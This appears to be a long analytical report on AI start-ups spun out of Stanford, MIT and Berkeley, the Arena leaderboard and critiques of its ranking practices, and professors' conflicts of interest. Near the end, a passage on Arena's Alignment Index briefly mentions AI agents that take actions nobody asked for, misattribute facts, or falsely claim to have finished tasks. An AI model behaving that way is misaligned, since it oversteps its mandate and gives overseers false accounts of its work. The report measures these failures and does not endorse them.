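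A university has enough computing power for research of this kind. Lahoti and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens). The four chips that a typical academic can use could do this in about a week. But the result may not hold in a much larger model.

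### Cartesia

Goel and Gu founded Cartesia in 2023 with Arjun Desai and Brandon Yang. Goel became chief executive, and Gu became chief scientist while keeping his post at Carnegie Mellon. The founding team adapted state-space models, an established engineering method, to deep learning. Cartesia's *Help us build the next generation of AI* overstates this by crediting them with inventing the models as doctoral students in Stanford's AI laboratory. Ré stayed at Stanford but was involved in the company's financing. Sarah Guo, an early investor, wrote in her newsletter, saranormous, that she had backed the four founders "in partnership with" him.

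Cartesia raised $27 million in a seed round. In *Announcing our seed round*, Goel justified the raise by arguing that transformers could handle only minutes of audio and cost too much to run in real time. The company next raised a $64 million Series A, as Garfinkle (2025) reported in *Cartesia, voice AI startup, raises $64 million Series A*. By September 2026 it had raised $186 million and had about 100 employees, according to *Cartesia*, Marks's profile for the investment research group Contrary.

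State-space models suit voice because audio is a long continuous signal, callers notice short delays, and a system speaking a sentence seldom needs an exact detail from much earlier. Cartesia (2024) reported a delay of 135 milliseconds for its first voice model, Sonic. Sonic 3, which supports 42 languages, responds in under 100 milliseconds, according to AWS's *Cartesia Sonic 3 text-to-speech model is now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026).

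Cartesia's Sonic-3.6, released in August 2026, took first place in the speech rankings of the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Releasebot's *Cartesia Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, listeners preferred it to Eleven v3, from the voice company ElevenLabs, in 92% of blind comparisons in American English. These results put Cartesia at the frontier of speech generation, but it is harder to judge how much S4 and Mamba contributed, because Cartesia also rebuilt its data, architecture and training methods in 2026.

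Cartesia depends on other developers for general intelligence. In October it launched Managed Agents, a service for automated phone calls, which scored 1115 on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, a ranking based on people's preferences between voice agents. A Google model led an earlier version of the ranking with 1046. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means that people would choose Cartesia's agent in about 60% of comparisons. But in these tests OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generated the agent's replies, and Cartesia's own models handled only speech recognition and synthesis.

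Callers also do not always prefer the model that completes the most tasks. In the earlier ranking, Google's leading model completed 75% of its tasks, while an older OpenAI model completed 89% but ranked lower.

Mamba is free to download, but Sonic is not. Cartesia publishes no weights for it, as gmagazine notes, and charges for access.

### Text diffusion and Inception

Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford helped develop diffusion models for images, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs. Diffusion is harder to apply to text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. In 2023 Aaron Lou, Chenlin Meng and Ermon published *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, which presented a method for data made of separate symbols. Their models were competitive with OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

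A common form of text diffusion works like this:

1. The software fills the space for the answer with placeholders.
2. The network looks at the prompt and the whole answer, and predicts every missing token at once.
3. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and turns the others back into placeholders.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the answer is complete. Some versions can also replace tokens they accepted earlier.

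A standard language model generates a 512-token answer in 512 passes through the network, one for each token. A diffusion model that finalizes 16 tokens in each pass needs 32 passes.

Each of those passes requires more calculation because the network processes all 512 positions. The method is still faster because generating one token at a time leaves most of a chip idle while it waits for data from memory. Lahoti and colleagues calculated that Mamba performs about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 could perform about 295. A diffusion model uses some of that spare capacity. The advantage should be smaller for a provider that already keeps its chips busy by answering many customers at once.

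Predicting several tokens at once can also cause errors. If two gaps could hold either "San Diego" or "New York", a network that chooses each word separately may produce "San York". Choosing fewer tokens in each pass reduces such errors but takes longer.

Ermon founded Inception to sell models of this kind and became its chief executive. He was still an associate professor at Stanford in March 2026, according to TWIML AI's *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon* (2026). The company launched its first model, Mercury, in February 2025. In *The Next Step for dLLMs*, Ermon called Mercury the first commercially available diffusion language model and announced a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures. Inception sells access to Mercury as a service and has not released the model's weights.

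Mercury 2 followed in February 2026. It can reason through a problem before it answers. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* and Noqta's *Inception Labs Launches Mercury 2* (2026) give the company's comparison with small, fast models from larger developers:

| Model | Tokens per second | Seconds to complete an answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | 1.7 |
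| Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 71 | not given |

Mercury 2 ran on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Inception did not control the hardware its rivals used. The table therefore compares the speeds customers get from each service, and the model's design accounts for only part of the difference. But labindex's *Mercury (Diffusion LLM)* lists another measurement of 929 tokens per second, which is not far below Inception's and about ten times the speed of other models of similar quality.

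The same page gives Mercury 2 a score of 33 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, which puts it among small models. Conffab's *Mercury 2 won't outthink frontier models but diffusion might out-iterate them* (2026), a developer's review, found it useful for real programming work and argued that ten quick attempts may produce a better program than one slow attempt by a stronger model. That is plausible when tests can identify the best attempt, but repeated attempts help less when they all fail because the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

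Speed also matters for agents, which may call a model dozens of times in a row. Thirty calls take less than a minute at 1.7 seconds each, but nearly 12 minutes at 23.4 seconds each.

### Liquid networks and Liquid AI

Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus worked on liquid networks at MIT, where Rus directed the computer science and AI laboratory. Their founding paper, written with Radu Grosu of the Vienna University of Technology, was *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020). It describes each artificial neuron with a differential equation:

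dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here x is the neuron's activity, τ is its normal response time and A is a learned constant. A small neural network computes f from the current input and activity. The neuron's actual response time is τ / (1 + τf). The network is called "liquid" because this response time changes with the input. If τ is one second and f is 0, the neuron takes about a second to respond. If the input raises f to 4, it takes a fifth of a second.

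The researchers took the idea from the nervous system of a roundworm, and in related work they used 19 such neurons to keep a car in its lane. A network that small takes little computing power to run and is easier to inspect than a large one. But solving differential equations is slow, and a language model has to store far more knowledge than a lane-keeping system.

Hasani's group moved closer to Stanford's research in 2022 by combining liquid networks with S4, and Gu and Dao counted the result as a state-space model. At Stanford, Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) developed a simpler version of S4 in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*. Jimmy Smith later joined Liquid AI and is named with Amini and Lechner on a paper in the company's *News and Updates*.

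Liquid AI's current language models keep the original aim of being small and efficient, but little of the original mechanism. The company described LFM2, released in July 2025, as a set of "structured, adaptive operators". Most of its layers are short convolutions, which combine each token with a few of its neighbours, and the rest use ordinary attention. The convolution layers contain gates that depend on the input, as the timing of a liquid neuron does, but Mamba and many other networks have such gates too. LFM2 has no differential equations and no neurons with variable response times.

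The World Economic Forum's *Liquid AI* describes the company as an MIT spin-off. Liquid AI announced its first large funding round, of $250 million, in *We raised $250M to scale capable and efficient general-purpose AI*. The jobs website Simplify's profile, *Liquid AI*, puts the company's total funding at $287.5 million and lists Qualcomm, Mercedes-Benz and the Mac software company MacPaw as partners.

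The models are small enough for phones, cars and laptops. One reasoning model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, needs less than a gigabyte of memory. The largest in the series, LFM2-24B-A2B, has 24 billion parameters but activates only about two billion for each token.

Training these models is no longer cheap by academic standards. Liquid AI increased the training data for LFM2.5 from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, that implies about 2 × 10²³ operations, two-thirds of the estimate for GLM-130B, which is 100 times larger. Training would take four years on four chips. The company spent more on training to get a better model that customers can run cheaply.

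Liquid AI calls LFM2 open source, but its licence allows free commercial use only by companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue. The European Open Source AI Index found published weights for LFM2-24B-A2B but no training data or training code (*LFM2*). LFM2-24B-A2B is therefore an open-weight model, and its licence is stricter than the MIT licence that Zhipu uses.

Liquid AI mostly compares its products with other small models rather than with frontier models. It also trains models for narrow fields. In a study accepted for a leading conference in 2026, one of its models came close to specialist systems at predicting and improving the properties of molecules, and it did better than larger models in most settings.

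### Together AI and FlashAttention

Ré also co-founded Together AI in 2022 with Stanford professor Percy Liang and the entrepreneurs Vipul Ved Prakash and Ce Zhang. Dao became its chief scientist and kept his post at Princeton. Together rents out GPUs and provides tools for training and running models. It also sells access to other developers' models, so it can earn money whichever design succeeds. PulseAugur's *Together AI releases Cartesia Sonic 3.5 for real-time TTS* reports that these models include Cartesia's Sonic 3.5.

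Dao's best-known work is FlashAttention, which he developed at Stanford in 2022 with co-authors including Ermon and Ré. It gives the same answer as standard attention but runs faster and uses less memory. Earlier software wrote the full table of N² scores to a GPU's main memory and then read it back. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks, processes each block in the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, and keeps only running totals.

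The number of operations still grows with N², but the extra memory grows only with N. In the team's tests, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast. FlashAttention became standard software for training transformers, because developers could adopt it without changing their models or risking a loss of quality. Three of its developers also worked on designs meant to replace attention. FlashAttention weakened the case for those designs by raising the text length at which they become clearly more efficient.

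### How far the designs have spread

None of the three companies has built a general-purpose frontier model. Cartesia leads in speech, Inception's Mercury 2 is very fast for its quality, and Liquid AI builds models that run on small devices.

Larger developers have adopted more from state-space research than from the other two ideas. Lahoti and colleagues report that Nvidia, Tencent and Moonshot AI's Kimi team have built large hybrids with layers such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, and that these match the performance of pure transformers much more efficiently. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, comes partly from Schmidhuber's research, so Stanford does not deserve all the credit. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their leading models, which may also contain such layers.

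Text diffusion has spread less, though Google demonstrated an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. Liquid networks in their original form have had almost no influence on large language models.

The start-ups did not reach the frontier themselves partly because they had too little money. Cartesia, Inception and Liquid AI together have about $520 million in known funding, not much more than Zhipu spent on research in 2025 alone. Another reason is that other companies could use their published research. Nvidia could use Mamba-2 without buying Cartesia or paying its founders, and could test it at a scale they could not afford. The founders' lead therefore lasted longest in speech, where they also had their own data, voices and customers.

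### NeoCognition and Noeri

Some newer founders build systems on top of other companies' models instead of competing on basic model design. NeoCognition, which announced $40 million in seed funding in April 2026, came from Ohio State University. Its founder Yu Su, a professor there, at first resisted investors' attempts to commercialise his research on AI agents, according to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*.

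Su said that current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time. Small errors can compound to produce that rate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 14-step task in just under half of its attempts. NeoCognition promises agents that learn the rules of a particular workplace as they work, which it calls building a world model. When it announced the funding, the company had about 15 employees, no public product and no published test to support Su's figure, so investors were backing the team mainly for its research record.

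Noeri raised $110 million in November 2026. Its investors include Nvidia and Menlo Ventures, which also backed Inception. Its co-chief executives, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, are Stanford professors, and Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* also names Guestrin as director of the Stanford AI Lab. Running a company while directing a university laboratory is a conflict of commitment. Fei-Fei Li, also a Stanford professor, is in a similar position with her company, World Labs.

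Noeri's software analyzes how a company works and proposes new instructions, tools or models for each task. Dina (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that a person approves every change. Customers own the systems they build. Choi and Guestrin argue that no business should depend on a central AI that also serves its competitors and whose terms can change at any time.

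Their main evidence comes from work with a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* that the two professors trained a small model to make better use of OpenAI's older models, and that Choi said the combination beat GPT-5 on the team's projects. This is a single case, described by the founders, and GPT-5 was more than a year old when Noeri launched. The small model also still relied on OpenAI's models for much of the work.

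## Berkeley and Arena: a student leaderboard that became a company

Arena ranks AI models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Developers pay Arena to test their models and advertise their positions in its rankings. Zhipu cited the rankings in its listing documents.

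### Berkeley's temporary laboratories

Berkeley's computer systems researchers work in laboratories that close after about five years. Companies sponsor each laboratory, and in return they see results early and meet the students. They get no exclusive rights, because the researchers release their software under open licences. When a program becomes popular, some of the researchers start a company to maintain it and sell a hosted version.

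AMPLab, which opened in 2011, developed Spark, a program for processing large datasets on many computers at once. The lab's researchers founded Databricks in 2013. The next laboratory, RISELab, developed Ray, which spreads AI work across machines, and its researchers founded Anyscale in 2019. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, co-founded both companies.

Researchers at the next lab, the Sky Computing Lab, wrote vLLM, which runs language models for many users at once. vLLM stores each conversation's keys and values in small blocks instead of reserving one long stretch of memory, so a GPU can serve more people. SGLang, from researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, reuses stored keys and values when several requests begin with the same text. vLLM's developers founded Inferact, and SGLang's developers founded RadixArk.

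Competitors can use the same open software, so the founders' main advantage is their experience, as at Black Forest Labs. Arena's code is also open, but its main asset is the many people who visit the site and vote, and a competitor cannot gain those voters by copying the code.

### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

LMSYS, a group of students and researchers based mainly at Berkeley, created Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to a list of posts from Arena, the project had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 tests of unreleased ones by April 2025. It had also collected over three million votes.

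The leaderboard became a company that spring under the name LMArena. *Arena*, a profile by the investor Lightspeed, lists Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Stoica as chairman.

| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---:|
| May 2025 | Raises $100 million in seed funding | $600 million |
| September 2025 | Launches a paid service, AI Evaluations | |
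| January 2026 | Raises $150 million; changes its name to Arena | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Reports annualised revenue of $100 million | |
| October 2026 | Raises $200 million | $3.1 billion |

Bort (2026) reports the first two valuations in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, and the other investors included the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

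The University of California owns part of the company because it bought shares. Its investment office, UC Investments, co-led the seed round with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (LMArena, 2025) and the next round with another firm, Felicis. The funding announcements do not mention Berkeley receiving shares in return for intellectual property.

Dilution has been mild. If the October valuation includes the new money, a 1% stake bought in the seed round would now be about 0.85% of the company, and its value would have risen from $6 million to about $26 million in 17 months.

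Arena's customers are AI developers and businesses choosing between models. Felicis wrote that the world's leading model developers use the paid service. Sacra explains that customers pay according to the number of battles (Arena's word for its comparisons), votes and prompts they use. Revenue therefore rises when developers are preparing new models and can fall when they are not. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the income is not recurring like a subscription's.

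Individuals still use the site for free. When it announced its revenue in June, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes in total.

### How votes become scores

A simple percentage of wins would be unfair, because a model that faced weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every competitor a positive strength, π, and assumes that

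P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Arena converts each model's strength, π, to a more readable score using the formula π = 10^(score/400). If model A scores 1,500 and model B scores 1,400, their strengths are about 5,623 (10^3.75) and 3,162 (10^3.5). The probability that A wins is 5,623 / (5,623 + 3,162), or about 64%.

Arena works in the opposite direction, from votes to scores. Its software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If A and B were the only models and A won 64 of 100 votes, the best fit would put A 100 points ahead.

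The method can also compare models that have never been paired directly. If B is 100 points ahead of a third model, C, then A is 200 points ahead of C and should win 76% of the time. Chatbot Arena at first used Elo ratings, which change after every game and depend on the order of the results. That suits chess players, whose skill changes. A released model usually stays the same, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes together.

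The calculation is reliable only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, the kinds of question stay similar over time, and a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that its software had turned into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias.

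Even after such a correction, the votes measure preference rather than accuracy. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, often because voters had preferred a confident, well-formatted answer to a correct one. Surge sells human evaluations of AI and competes with Arena, and it chose its own standard for a correct vote. But developers have also acted on the belief that style wins votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the ranking.

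### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presented the most detailed criticism of the ranking. It combined data on about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from LMArena's public releases. The team also collected 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025 to look for unnamed models, and studied 197,000 conversations between users and Cohere's models.

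Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models Arena ranks. Another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses that Cohere had submitted several models and that the study grew out of the company's complaint in November 2024 that Arena was showing one of them too rarely. Cohere would benefit from many of the changes the paper recommends. Other researchers can check the shares of votes against public data but cannot fully repeat the training experiment, because it used a private Cohere dataset.

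Singh and colleagues found that large developers privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 unnamed models on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and university labs had none.

Large developers also received far more votes and prompts. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much data as a group of academic and non-profit labs that included Stanford, Princeton, the Allen Institute and Berkeley. That ratio implies that the group received less than 1% of the data.

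Several practices contributed to this gap. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Each additional private variant also brought in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer that ran its own model saw every question sent to it, while one that relied on another company's servers could request only 20% of its model's data.

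Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort scores if the questions people ask change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model retired before the change doesn't benefit from being good at Russian. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied by task, retiring one halfway through changed the final order of all four.

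To test whether training on Arena data helps, the team trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from Berkeley and other universities.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
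|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-style questions but did not improve general knowledge. It may help partly because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The subjects are also uneven. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from the previous month, had warned that models could adapt to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

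### How choosing the best variant raises a score

Private testing can inflate a score even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten such variants, and each measured score has a typical random error of 10 points. The developer keeps the variant with the highest score, and that score is probably too high by chance.

For ten independent errors that follow a normal distribution, the largest is on average 1.54 times the typical error. The chosen variant is therefore expected to score about 15 points too high. More variants increase the effect, but each additional one adds less:

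| Variants tested | Expected overestimate, if the typical error is 10 points |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

A model with a 15-point lead over another wins only 52% of the votes between them, a difference few users would notice. That lead can still change a model's rank when the top scores are close.

The effect depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, the typical error is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes. The earlier selection does not bias new votes cast after release. If the chosen variant receives another 2,000 votes, the expected overestimate falls from 15 points to about six when Arena combines them with the first 1,200, and to zero when Arena counts only the new votes.

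Variants usually differ, and then the developer also gains by finding one that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text, but about 100 points for only ten in a summary box. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and both depend on how much the simulated variants differ.

The team also ran two small experiments on the real site. They submitted the same Cohere image model twice under different names, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlapped in both experiments, so the second gap could also be partly luck.

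### Arena's reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company welcomed some of the recommendations and rejected most of the criticisms.

LMArena's best argument was that the selection effect is small. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread that produced the simulated gain of 100 points. It estimated that a developer testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. The rough formula above gives 14 points in that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible. The company added that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good test should help developers find their best one. That is true if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters, but a developer can also select for long answers or a flattering tone.

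LMArena correctly said that the two scores for identical models were within the expected margin of error. This does not answer the objection, because a developer can exploit that margin by submitting several copies and publishing the highest score.

LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy was unclear on this. A university lab with one model also benefits less from an equal right to submit models than a company with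 dozens.

LMArena disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the figure at 40.9%. The figures differ largely because Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%. LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, saying this gave users a better experience.

The company also rejected the training result as evidence about its rankings, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by an AI rather than by human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation among ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena questions would gain as much with human voters. The experiment shows that the data is useful for training, but how much that training would raise a real Arena score remains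 uncertain.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The abstract of that version still reports the 27 private variants but attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. Also in 2025, Huang and colleagues at MIT found that removing a tiny, carefully chosen fraction of votes could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. This means that the top few models are often too close to separate, even if nobody cheats.

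### Rule changes since the study

LMArena changed its rules within a month. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) said that all developers could test several variants. If a developer tested more than ten at once, the score would be "provisional" until the released model received 2,000 new votes. The company also promised a public list of retired models and, from July, the release of all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

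In July Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appeared often, so that those models would not dominate the calculation. In September it extended the warning label, now called "preliminary", to every model it had tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. But it no longer specified how many new votes would remove the label.

By April 2026, Arena no longer promised to release all leaderboard votes. The policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) commits the company only to releasing "a fraction of the data". The policy lowers the minimum for a stable score from 3,000 votes to 1,000, which by the formula above allows a typical error of about 11 points. It also requires at least 20% of battles to be between publicly available models. Up to 80% can therefore include an unreleased model, so much of the volunteers' effort may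 go into private tests.

The same policy tightened some rules for developers. A company that wants its score published shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena will remove the model from the leaderboard if they differ. This addresses what Meta did with Llama 4, when it tested a different version from the one it released. The later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keep both requirements and limit the leaderboard to models available to the public worldwide.

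Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit how many variants each developer could test at a time, for example to three, and to publish every private score. Arena has adopted neither of these stronger measures. Outsiders can see that a score is preliminary, but not how many unsuccessful variants came before it.

### An evaluator paid by the developers it ranks

Arena has a conflict of interest because the developers it ranks are also its customers. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict because bond issuers pay for their ratings. Arena earns more when developers buy more testing, so a strict limit on private variants could reduce its income. A customer that dislikes its rank can also take its business elsewhere.

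Some of Arena's investors also have stakes in companies whose models it ranks. Andreessen Horowitz led the first funding round of Black Forest Labs, whose FLUX models appear in Arena's image rankings, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI.

There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a rank to please a customer or an investor. Voters do not know which model they are judging, and Arena would lose most of its value if developers and the public stopped trusting it. But Arena sets the rules, including which votes to discard, how often to show a model, when to retire it and what to measure.

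That discretion has grown as Arena has moved beyond simple votes. In June 2026 it began ranking AI agents by signals such as how often users correct them. Arena redefined two of these signals within two weeks that autumn. One of them, steerability, had measured only how well a model recovered after a correction, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena explained that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and that the old score did not reflect this advantage. The change is reasonable, and Arena described it publicly, but it also helped the developers most likely to be large customers.

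Arena launched an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, the day it announced its latest funding. The index measures how often agents take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first version, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. In the announcement, Arena presented itself as the neutral third party the world needs to check whether AI is safe in real use. A company in that position needs to let outsiders verify its results, and Arena's reduced commitment to publishing data makes this harder.

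Arena pays for some outside scrutiny through its Academic Partnerships Program, announced in February 2026, which funds independent research on evaluation. These grants can support useful work, but researchers who depend on them have their own conflict of interest when they study Arena.

### Whether public funding could have sustained Arena

The argument for forming a company is that a university could not have run the service at its present size. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) reported that the number of users had grown more than 25-fold in a year. Arena pays other companies for access to their models, and it needs computers for images, video and agents. It also needs permanent staff to add models, block fraudulent votes and answer developers, whereas students graduate and research grants usually pay for new results over a few years.

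A public research grant might have covered the computing alone. At an assumed two cents per conversation, 700 million conversations would cost $14 million, and the US National Science Foundation typically gives each of its AI research institutes about $20 million over five years. Staff and the newer tests of agents and video would add a great deal to the cost, and no public funder had offered to pay for them.

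Ranking language models, however, does not require a service this large. Giving 400 models 3,000 votes each takes 600,000 battles, because each vote compares two models. The Berkeley project had collected five times as many before it became a company. Only about one conversation in nine now produces a vote, and in the rest people are mostly using expensive models for free. Public money could probably have sustained a smaller, slower leaderboard that published every private test, but developers would have had less reason to wait for its results before releasing a model.

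## Professors who own AI companies while advising governments or testing models

A professor who owns part of an AI company can have the same kind of conflict of interest as Arena if they also advise a government, oversee another developer or publish model rankings. American universities and research funders have detailed rules on outside interests, but these mainly protect funded research and the time a professor owes the university.

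### Federal and university rules

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) requires universities to collect financial disclosures from the researchers it funds. *Chapter IX* of NSF's grant guide requires researchers to report any significant financial interest, including a spouse's or dependent child's, that the funded work could reasonably appear to affect. Shares are exempt only if they are worth no more than $10,000 and make up no more than 5% of the company. A professor who owns 1% of a start-up worth $100 million must therefore report the $1 million stake. Consulting fees and other payments are exempt up to $10,000 a year.

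A university official then decides whether the interest could "directly and significantly" affect the research. If so, the official can require public disclosure, independent monitoring, a new research plan or the sale of the shares. The official can also let the work continue without conditions if its benefits outweigh the risk. Universities must report a conflict to NSF only if they cannot manage it or have allowed the work to continue without conditions.

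Rules for federally funded health research are stricter. The threshold for a significant financial interest is $5,000, and shares in a private company count regardless of value, as the University of Hawaii's *What does significant financial interests mean* explains.

Universities also limit how much time professors can spend on outside work. Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities* allows full-time professors 13 days of consulting per quarter, or about one day a week. Washington University in St. Louis also allows an average of one day a week. The University of California allows 39 days in a nine-month academic year. Its policy requires professors to get approval before they found a company and sets conditions for involving students, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*.

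Part-time professors at Stanford may consult for longer. If F is the fraction of full-time work they do for the university, the quarterly limit is:

days = 13F + 78(1 − F)

A professor on a half-time appointment can therefore consult for 45.5 days per quarter. The limit does not apply during unpaid leave.

Stanford University's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* bars full-time professors from serving as a company's chief executive. They may use a title such as "Chief Scientific Advisor", but a management job normally requires full leave, and a sabbatical does not qualify. The professors who run Inception and Noeri would therefore normally need leave, a part-time appointment or an exception.

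Stanford professors also need approval to start a company or to acquire 5% or more of one related to their university work. They may make only incidental use of university resources for the company, and they generally cannot accept research funding from it. To involve a student, they need written approval from the dean and the department chair, which Stanford grants only rarely. The internships that Tsinghua students held at Zhipu, their professor's company, would need such approval at Stanford.

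Stanford keeps professors' disclosures and its plans for managing their conflicts of interest confidential unless the law or a research funder requires otherwise, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a professor has followed the rules.

### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor behind ImageNet, is chief executive of World Labs, which she founded in 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. The company develops world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to an action. Its product Marble turns a text description or a picture into a three-dimensional scene that users can explore. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* puts the company's total funding at $1.23 billion and its reported valuation at $5 billion in early 2026.

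In 2024 Li opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut them down in an emergency. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), an opinion article for Fortune, Li argued that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. She also warned that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, and that universities would lose access to models they needed for teaching and research.

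Fortune described Li as a computer scientist and did not mention World Labs, although her interest in the company was already public. In July, techyes had reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company's investors included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most active opponents, and Radical Ventures, a fund where Li was a partner.

*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) criticised the omission. It also disputed Li's account of the kill switch, reporting that State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had amended the bill to clarify that the requirement did not apply to open models. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, a later article by Lovely, pointed out that Nancy Pelosi and a group of members of Congress had cited Li's article without mentioning her company. Lovely favoured the bill, but readers can check the omissions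 for themselves.

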